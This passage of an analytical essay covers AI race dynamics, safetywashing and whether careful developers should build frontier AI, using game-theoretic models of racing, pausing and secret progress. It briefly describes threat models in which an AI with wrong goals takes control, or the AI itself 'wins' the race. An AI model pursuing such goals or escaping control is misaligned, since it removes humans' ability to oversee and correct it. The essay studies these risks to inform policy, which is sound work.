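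A company can train a model to weigh harms and still be responsible, instead of the model, for the result, much as it is responsible for a badly designed brake. The concern about responsibility is a good reason to reject the excuse that "the AI decided".

### Constraints that reassure without protecting

Visible ethical features can also make people less careful. Customers may stop checking a system's work, and regulators may conclude that the builder has the problem under control. If the features do little, everyone is worse off than they would be with a system they knew was dangerous. Presenting other work as safety progress is known as "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

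Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used standard tests to compute a general capability score for each of dozens of language models, then compared it with the model's scores on tests meant to measure safety. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model without adding any protection and truthfully report a higher score on a "safety" test. The study doesn't show how often companies use these tests to mislead.

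Competitors also accuse each other of empty safety measures. After OpenAI announced an agreement with the defence department in February 2026, Amodei told his employees that the "safety layer" in it was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the California court describes. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic's own two limits on military use raise a similar problem, since the company could neither see violations nor stop them. The public could learn what Anthropic had asked for, but had no way to learn whether the department complied.

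False reassurance is a reason to test constraints and publish the results, including the failures. It justifies leaving a constraint out only if nobody can test it, or if people would relax so much that they lost more safety than the constraint provided. Leaving it out does not guarantee that customers will be careful, because many won't know it is missing.

### If a law required the constraint

Some of these objections apply only when the builder chooses the constraints. They would not apply, for example, if a legislature required every model sold in its country to refuse help with making nerve agents.

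| Objection | Effect of the law |
|---|---|
| **Handicap to careful builders** | Disappears among the builders the law covers, but remains against those abroad |
| **Company's right to decide** | Disappears, because elected lawmakers made the decision |
| **Contested values and wrong refusals** | Little dispute about the values, but chemists still face wrong refusals |
| **Machines as moral agents** | Unchanged, though a simple filter avoids it |
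| **False reassurance** | Unchanged unless somebody tests the refusals |

Hartford's case for unrestricted models comes closest to opposing all constraints, since it counts against every limit that the user did not choose. On this view, a law is worse than a company's policy, because a user who dislikes one company's refusals can try another company's model, but has no alternative if every company must refuse. Yet a common rule is an attractive answer to the handicap argument because it binds every company. The broader the rule, the more harmless work it blocks, so preserving users' choice and avoiding the handicap are easiest to reconcile through narrow limits on harms that almost everyone wants to prevent.

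## Should careful people build the technology or stay out?

A chemist called George has finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague says he isn't keen on them either, but the laboratory will carry on without George, and the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who would probably speed up the research.

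The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George in 1973 to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. He thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job, since his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he was more certain that it wasn't obvious. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If George had to give it up whenever somebody worse would otherwise take the job, other people's plans would decide how he lives.

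Many people who think advanced AI could be disastrous face a similar choice. They can either help build it, hoping to be more careful than whoever would take their place, or stay out.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's reasoning in a 1975 paper, which the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He noticed that it would also excuse working as a hired killer, or as a gas chamber supervisor at Bergen-Belsen, because somebody will always take the job. But Glover judged acts by their results and thought the reasoning was hard to refute on that view, so he looked for results that the weapons scientist had left out.

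A scientist who refuses a weapons research job for moral reasons will probably look for useful work instead, which the other applicants might not do if they were turned down. Taking the job makes the research a little more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle makes it a little less so. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If George takes the job planning to do just enough to avoid being fired, he will have to deceive people every day, and that habit is hard to keep out of the rest of his life.

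Glover admitted that these effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting. He also had little sympathy for refusing merely to keep one's hands clean, because other people may suffer as a result. He named that attitude after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live by this principle, but thought admiring someone's character is different from agreeing with their decision.

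Williams's objection could justify staying out of AI even if someone worse took the vacant place. Under Glover's approach, the answer depends on the consequences, and the AI companies that call themselves careful have chosen to argue in terms of consequences too.

### The argument for taking part

Anthropic justifies its existence with much the same argument as the older chemist. It has said that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety among the leaders. It also says that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and that a leading company can set standards that its rivals then copy. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In 2025 he also argued that if democratic countries had a clear lead, they could use part of it to learn how their models work before building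 much more powerful ones. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Our joining does not speed the others up much.
3. We will be more careful than the others when it counts.
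4. That care will change the outcome.

Some invented numbers show how the premises fit together. Suppose that without the careful company, the first powerful AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The careful company joins, has a 25% chance of finishing first, and would run a risk of only 10%. If its rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls to

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

But a new competitor may make the others hurry. If w is the newcomer's chance of winning, v its own risk, r the rivals' original risk and a the amount by which its arrival raises their risk, joining helps only when

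w(r − v) > (1 − w)a

With r at 30%, the benefit disappears at these points:

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Newcomer's own risk | Rise in rivals' risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 6.7 points |
| 25% | 20% | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 20% | 1.1 points |

A careful company that is unlikely to win therefore has to be sure that it barely affects the others. As a rough comparison, in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a fifth equal team to four raises the risk from 75% to 80% when enmity and maximum capability are both 1 and no team knows its own strength.

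### The argument for staying out or slowing down

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, thinks people concede too quickly that they are in an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three simple games. In one, an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth 10. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In another, a "suicide race", any building destroys both players' property, so neither has a reason to build even if the other does.

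Her third game lies halfway between them. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed. Otherwise the arms race goes on as usual. These are the expected payoffs, with A's first:

| | B stays out | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A does best by making the same choice as B, as in the stag hunt between the two builders deciding whether to keep a constraint. A player who builds alone loses 1, and is as likely to lose 10 in the disaster as to gain 10 from the other player.

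If the probability of disaster is p instead of 50%, building alone has a payoff of 9 − 20p, which is better than staying out as long as p is below 45%. If the other player is going to build anyway, joining in has a payoff of −1 − 10p, compared with −10 for staying out, so joining in is better as long as p is below 90%. Grace chose the numbers only for illustration, and points out that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of building the AI. If each player loses 100 in a disaster instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only if p is below about 8%. The 90% limit stays the same, because a player who stays out suffers the same disaster. As in Tan's model, a worse disaster is a reason to hold back only if the rival might hold back too.

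*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches a stag hunt by another route. It starts from the payoffs that supporters of a race between countries seem to assume, then changes them in three steps. Each row shows what one country gets:

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
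| **After counting more of the risks** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting the size of the prize** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the last row, each does better by holding back if the other also holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters, and that order comes from judgment. Someone who thinks AGI would bring lasting military dominance can reject the doubt in the second step about the size of the prize, and keep the value of racing alone at 4.

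In every row, racing is still better than holding back against a country that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the opponent is certain to race. They argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to do so. They add that extinction might be much worse than living under a rival's dominance, in which case even ranking 1 above 0 could be wrong.

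Their other main objection is that racing weakens the ability to stop. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the most capable AI it has built stays below the limit of what it could handle safely. Safety research raises that limit, and testing shows when the developer is about to cross it. But a warning is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Much of the safety work meant to make a race survivable, such as tests for dangerous abilities and hidden goals, therefore loses its value in a race. If development also goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

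People who stay out can still try to slow dangerous work. Grace lists ways to do this, including persuading researchers and funders to abandon such work, moving money into other research, and agreeing on precautions before they are needed. Some people fear that campaigning for this would lead AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies. Grace answers that many of those researchers are worried themselves, and that people who need friends in the companies can leave the campaigning to others.

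### Is it coming anyway?

The first premise is nearly certain if it means only that companies will keep building more capable AI, since several already compete to do so. It is much less certain that every valuable technology arrives as soon as somebody can make it. Grace's counterexamples include human cloning, nuclear energy and genetic modification. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace says the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

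These cases show that societies can hold back technologies that many people want, even when the delay does harm. They are weaker evidence that careful individuals can do so by refusing to work on a technology. Much of the restraint came from regulators, laws or strong professional disapproval, which restrained careless people too. The cases are therefore a better argument for campaigning for a common rule than for quietly declining a job.

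Even when somebody else would build the same thing, they might build it later. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that two years after one group could destroy the world with AI, five others could. He concluded that restraint by the leaders only postpones the problem. She thinks even one year could be worth a lot, since safety researchers would have more time to work, and governments and the public might change their minds. If it takes a year to replace George, then the older chemist's claim that his refusal makes no difference is too strong.

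George would also be filling a job that already exists. Somebody who founds an AI company creates a competitor that no one else was about to found, so what matters is the effect of adding one more company. An engineer who applies to an existing company is closer to George's position, but good replacements may be scarce, and if the company can't find one, the engineer's refusal slows it down.

Because only a few groups can build the most advanced systems, each is harder to replace. If one of four gave up, no fifth company would be ready to take over at once. But many of its staff, customers and chips would go to the other three, which might then move faster. How much the field slowed would depend on how much of the lost effort the other three recovered, and nobody has measured that.

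### Does joining speed the others up?

Glover tells a story that bears on the second premise. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals a different villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl and leaves with a full meal, believing that they have harmed no one.

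The villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for their share, even if it is too small to notice. He contrasted this with an election, where an extra vote for a candidate with a comfortable lead doesn't affect who wins.

Small accelerations in AI development can add up. If six careful companies each bring dangerous systems forward by one month, each can say that a month hardly matters, but together they have taken away half a year that people could have used to prepare.

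A careful company that enters the field can speed up the rivals it hopes to stay ahead of. Its entry makes investors take the technology more seriously, and the company may publish methods that others use. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of the company's models, which is easier than making the same advances themselves. *Against racing to AGI* adds the danger of theft. On a five-level scale of security, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 protects against the most determined efforts of a powerful state.

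A careful company could slow its rivals by taking their staff and customers. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spreading the same resources over more companies still brings AGI sooner.

People's actions can also change how many others do the same, an effect Glover calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, every seller gives the next person more reason to sell. A serious new AI company can likewise convince others that a race has begun. The same can happen between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it. Such judgments are uncertain, because outsiders can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. But a company that justifies moving fast by citing a race with China should consider whether it could be helping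 to start one.

If a company is already among the leaders, much of its effect on the pace of development has already happened. Closing down would not undo that effect, and its researchers might move to less careful firms. This is a reason to stay, but it applies even to a company that should never have started, so it does little to justify the original decision.

### Will careful people stay careful?

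The older chemist wants George in the laboratory because George would do the work slowly. A careful AI company cannot help by working slowly. Few rivals will copy the standards of a company whose models nobody buys, and a company that is behind has no lead to give up for the sake of caution. To be useful in the way Anthropic describes, it must do the dangerous work about as well as its rivals.

Building the technology takes a great deal of money, and investors expect a return. Employees may own shares that rise in value when a model comes out on time. People who think the company is moving too fast may leave, and those who stay are more comfortable with the pace. Glover worried about a scientist who had to pretend every day, but a company can become less careful while everyone in it believes what they say.

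Believing the third premise can even weaken it. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals has a reason to release its own AI model first whenever they come close. This incentive is the saviour premium in Tan's model. The company can use the argument to justify almost any single compromise, just as the older chemist's argument could justify almost any job.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic briefly hid some safeguards to avoid delaying Fable 5, but it also kept its two limits on military use when that put a great deal of business at risk. *Against racing to AGI* notes that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. News reports said OpenAI had not given the team the promised 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI had people who took the risk seriously and still reportedly broke that promise, so good intentions at the start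 are weak evidence for the third premise. A commitment that outsiders can check and that would be expensive to break is better evidence.

### Would their care change the outcome?

Suppose that making an advanced AI safe took two extra weeks. Almost any company that understood the danger would do it, careful or not. If it took twenty years, even a careful company with a six-month lead wouldn't have time. A careful company matters most for problems between these extremes, which it would have time to solve but its rivals would skip. Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from problems in that range.

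Grace is sceptical because, she argues, the feelings of whoever switches on a superhuman AI matter very little if it would pursue goals that people can't accept. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she makes the same point about the race, saying that the winner may be the AI itself. Even so, she wrote in 2022 that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

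Technical care also covers only some of the risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. An AI with the wrong goals could take control. People could use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else. A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Repeated shocks could wear down society until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. A careful company might prevent an AI takeover through good engineering. Preventing the others depends heavily on laws, treaties and public institutions, which need time to adapt. Even a careful company shortens that time if it speeds up the field.

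A company that doesn't win can still make a difference if rivals adopt its methods, but people outside the companies can develop safety methods too. Grace built a spreadsheet model of two sides that divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with mediocre values. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If the careful side puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival.

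In Grace's model, the careful side should still put everything into safety. The example counts only the risk of doom and assumes that this risk falls in proportion to safety work. Racing without precautions leaves the risk at 7% whoever wins, while giving up the race and helping the rival with safety research lowers it to 3.5%. This depends on the rival using the research, and on the careful side being able to do it without building AGI. Grace says the models have many flaws, and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the advice.

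The strongest reply is that good safety research needs the most advanced models. *Against racing to AGI* grants that such models let researchers study something closer to the real danger, and that capable AI can help with the research. But the people who study the models need not be the ones who build them. If existing companies gave outside researchers enough access, founding another company to do safety research would be hard to justify.

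### What evidence would change the answer?

Williams's objection can't be answered with a forecast. A chemist can refuse to make weapons without proving that the world will have fewer of them, and an engineer can refuse on the same grounds to build AGI. But the engineer can't then claim that refusing made anyone safer.

For those who judge by results, the most useful evidence would be a careful company stopping a profitable project because its own tests showed danger, and not restarting it even as a rival caught up. That would support the third premise far better than a mission statement. If the company regularly found reasons to continue despite such results, or loosened its tests as rivals got closer, a fair-minded supporter should start to doubt the argument.

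Evidence that rivals copied a careful company's standards would also favour taking part, but only if they would not have adopted them anyway. It would be some evidence of this if they adopted a safeguard soon after the careful company did, before any law or accident gave them another reason. The case against taking part would be stronger if rivals moved up their releases after the careful company launched a model, or caught up by copying it. Records of what happens when senior researchers leave would show how replaceable they are. If outside researchers with good access to models produced safety methods as useful as those from the leading companies, there would be less reason to build models in order to study them.

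The argument for taking part is strongest for someone who joins an existing company to work on safety, because that person does little to speed the company up and may improve its methods. It is weaker for an engineer who would mainly make the models more capable. It is weakest for the founder of another frontier company, who can't truthfully say that someone else would have taken the same job.

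## Does it help if one builder slows down and the others do not?

A careful company can keep building AI, but more slowly than its rivals. If disaster comes from whichever system is most advanced, slowing down reduces the danger only when the careful company is in the lead. If every company's systems add to the danger, slowing down helps somewhat even when the company is behind. In both cases, the benefit depends largely on what its rivals do next.

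### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this choice in their September 2026 paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, from speed 0 (pausing) to speed 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge also improves, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The safety threshold is the highest AI capability that safety knowledge is good enough for at a given moment.

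There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. This rate can rise as the leader gets further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

If the firms race, both go at full speed whatever happens. If they pace, they advance together along the threshold at speed g and never run any risk. Under pacing, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader stops to wait, either at once or after racing a little further.

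A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit that it advances, and shrinks at rate β for each unit that its rival advances, with α larger than β. When both race, profits therefore grow at α − β a year. When both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Let r be the discount rate, and suppose for simplicity that the hazard rate is a constant λ above the threshold. Starting from the threshold, each unit of current profit is then worth

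pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the extra risk from racing, and the right side is the growth both firms give up by pacing. When the hazard rate isn't constant, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1 a year, pacing is worth more to both firms than racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year.

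This calculation compares the value of two joint outcomes, and firms won't necessarily reach the better one. Above 5%, pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing does not stop being one. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress goes on hurting it as much as before. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the regions are:

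| Effective hazard per year | Possible equilibrium | Better for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only | Racing |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 10%, two firms can stay stuck in a race that both would rather end, and neither can escape it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the threshold slows to speed g until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows to g too, both are permanently safe. If the rival always races, the leader gets a short period without risk but loses its lead and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

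The firm's position also determines whether its restraint makes anyone safer. If the two firms are level and one slows down, the other still takes the most capable AI just as far past the threshold, so the chance of disaster is the same as if both had raced. Restraint by a firm that is behind can even be harmful, because the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and may decide to race on instead.

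Pacing can also start too late. Existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that are far past the threshold would have to give up years of growth while still running a risk. Beyond a certain distance, even firms following the pacing strategy would race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits in the table from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Patience also helps, as would concern for people outside the firms, whose losses the model leaves out.

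A firm can also make its restraint conditional, pacing as long as its rival does and racing forever if the rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms following this rule can keep pacing in the middle region, where a firm that slowed down unconditionally would only fall behind.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

A conditional promise works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Firms can see their rivals' released models, but usually not the ones their rivals are training or using internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model.

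A firm that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for a time L. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm that cheated has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because neither firm can exceed speed 1. The firm that cheated earns higher profits from that lead until a disaster occurs. A longer delay before detection makes the lead larger and cheating more attractive.

If the discount rate is 20% a year and the other numbers are unchanged, the model's formula implies that firms can keep pacing with a delay of up to about 8 months when the hazard is 6% a year, and up to about 4 years when it is 10%. If the hazard is below 5%, firms can't keep pacing, however short the delay. Above 15%, each firm does best by pacing anyway, so the delay doesn't matter.

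A company that wants its rivals to slow down with it therefore has a reason to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting in outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. Their model may understate the value of this openness, because it treats an AI as harmless until its release. If people can steal an internal model, or it can cause damage while its developers are using it, secret racing endangers everyone long before the rival finds out.

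### One careful company among three

Gan considers an 18-month race between three AI companies that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each company's systems contribute a third of the total danger, so any one company can reduce it. During the race, each company spends half of its computing power on making its AI more capable.

The common rule, which stretches the period to 69 months, cuts that share to 0.06%. The shares differ because a racing company requires a much larger safety gain before it accepts a month's delay. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and a month's delay reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize.

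The risk over those 69 months is 5.8% if each company spends 5% of its computing power on safety, as in the 75% case, and 4.1% if each spends 25%. If companies that are still racing are made to spend 25% on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 53.6%. They respond to the extra safety by racing harder, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. For the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, can't slow the race in Gan's model.

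Now suppose one company restrains itself and the other two respond in whatever way suits them best. The last column is calculated from the model's formula for the prize. When all three race, each company has a 33% chance of winning it.

| Careful company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same | Careful company's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
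| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | About 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | About 15% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | About 1% |

A company that acts alone lowers the risk by up to 18 percentage points. That is a large benefit for the world, but it is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve at the same research share, and the company gives up almost all chance of winning the prize. A common rule that delayed everyone by at most 12 months would lower the risk to 47%, so the risk falls further when all three companies slow down moderately than when one nearly stops.

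Most of the 18 points come from the careful company's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 points. They slow down because they no longer need to hurry to beat the careful company. But for small changes in speed, rivals in the three-company model slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the other value a company has at stake, and speed up if it is worth less.

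Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to adopt the common pace would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. That follows if companies choose a constant speed once and stick to it, as they do in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a broken promise by speeding up, so a promise can sometimes hold.

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. The comparison between one company and three is more useful than any single percentage, but it assumes that danger adds up across companies. If only the most advanced system mattered, one company's restraint would not reduce the danger while two equally capable rivals kept racing.

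### What if every company published its findings?

In Gan's model, the three companies would slow down to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately.

When findings are private, extra research advances a company's own AI and improves its chance of winning. When everyone publishes at once, the same research advances all three companies' AIs equally, so nobody gets ahead, and the danger from all three increases. A company deciding whether to do more research then weighs the full increase in danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, as it would under the common rule.

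The result holds only if every company publishes all its research immediately. A company that delays publication by a few months, or keeps some research to itself, gains a head start, which brings back part of the race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, and people who want to misuse the findings.

The result therefore does not show that one careful company should publish its discoveries when its rivals do not, because those rivals could use them without sharing anything in return. Publishing safety findings is different, because a rival that copies them becomes safer without necessarily becoming faster.

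### How long can a leader afford to wait?

A builder that is clearly ahead can reduce the risk much more by slowing down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same kind of model to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint 12-month pause lowers it only slightly further, to 27%.

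A six-month lead can cover a 12-month pause because the follower depends on copying the leader. Let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own progress each month, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. While both are moving at the same pace, the leader is ahead by

G/(a + δG) months

If the leader stops, the follower's progress slows as there is less left to copy. It needs

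ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months

to catch up. When copying accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress, the second figure is twice the first. When the follower copies nothing, the two are equal, and a six-month lead lasts six months.

The leader doesn't have to stop completely. In Gan's scenario, it stays ahead as long as it uses roughly 0.9% of its computing power for capability research. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But even a slowdown that preserves the lead shrinks it, which leaves less time for a pause later.

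These results are the strongest evidence for slowing down alone, but they depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as either finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. Without that assumption, the follower goes on building dangerous systems after the leader has finished, and a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79% instead of 7%.

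The assumption about copying also matters. A company leading a crowded field may have several rivals close behind that can copy one another when it stops, which would leave it less time than Gan's leading country.

### Is the race a trust problem?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between countries to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust problem. Each country would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. People who think one-sided restraint is pointless usually picture a prisoner's dilemma instead.

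Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that supporters of racing make, that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that countries act rationally to protect their own survival. If both are true, a country close to winning gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres before it finishes. The country also risks losing control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They conclude that a rational country would rather have nobody build superintelligence than win the race.

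They illustrate this with an example in which a country gets a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 1 + q for racing. Holding back is therefore better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%, so with these payoffs a country needs only a little trust in its rival.

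In another example from the same paper, holding back takes a lot of trust. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build unless it is more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. Both examples are trust problems, but a modest gesture might be enough to end the race in the first and would achieve very little in the second.

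Whether the race is a trust problem depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. In Gan's game between countries, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each side and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The 3.2 assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when only one country advances. If that chance were above 34%, the secret advance would be worth less than the joint pause, and the game would be a trust problem.

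Companies have more reason than the countries Katzke and Futerman describe to race while others hold back, because they compete for a commercial prize and the public would bear part of the harm from any disaster. But companies also deal with one another repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation and the promise of future cooperation can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt.

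The incentive to cheat also gets stronger during a joint pause, because computing power keeps growing and a country that breaks the agreement later can catch up faster. In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. With the assumed monitoring costs, the two countries have reason to keep the agreement only until about month 19. Halving those costs extends this to about month 32.

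### When would a country pause out of self-interest?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026) calculate how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for a self-interested country to pause. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses removes this risk but is less likely to win.

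A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both countries C. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, skipping precautions improves a country's chances less. For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these limits:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
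|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Between the two limits, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so whether they both pause depends on trust. Below the lower limit both race, and above the higher one both pause even without assurance that the other will.

The outcome is different when one country is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a rival gains by skipping precautions, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4. If C is also above about 3.6, the leader's pause makes the follower pause too, because the follower would rather lose safely than take a dangerous chance at winning.

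Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The leader's restraint still lowers the chance of losing control from 15% to about 6%, because the leader wins about 62% of the time despite its precautions. If the two countries are equally capable, a pause by one lowers the chance only to about 12%.

"Pause" is misleading here, because a country that pauses can still win. The model is a better fit for a builder that keeps its constraints and goes on competing than for one that stops. It also assumes that the loser gives up once somebody has won. The 15% is an assumption based on expert surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes to show that governments increasingly fear losing control. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how much military or economic advantage a government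 would give up. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until people can build it safely.

### When restraint lowers the risk, and when it backfires

A builder that slows down alone lowers the risk most when it is well ahead, uses the time for safety research, and resumes before anyone overtakes it. A builder without a lead can still help if every company's systems add to the danger, or if its rivals want to slow down and are only waiting for proof that somebody else will. Those rivals have to see the slowdown, so a builder that keeps it quiet loses much of the benefit.

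Restraint by one builder helps little if that builder is level with or behind a rival and the danger comes from the most advanced system. It also helps little if the commitment is so burdensome that the builder soon has to abandon it. These limits apply much less to constraints that hardly affect speed. A classifier that adds 1% to computing costs gives rivals almost no advantage, so a builder can keep it whatever they do.

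A pause can increase risk if it starts too late. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a single company that pauses for 12 months and keeps its current model in use. Computing power grows during the pause, so the company moves through the later, more dangerous stages faster when it resumes. A pause at the start of the 18-month period lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the model in use is still fairly safe. If the pause starts after month 12.8, a year of using the more dangerous model adds more risk than the faster progress later removes. The calculation assumes that the danger of developing new models rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, even an early pause could add risk.

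Restraint also backfires when it puts a more dangerous builder in front. In Gan's model of two countries, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's programme safer but raises the risk for the world. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. A leader that intends to give up some of its lead for safety should therefore slow down early, and keep enough of the lead to finish first.

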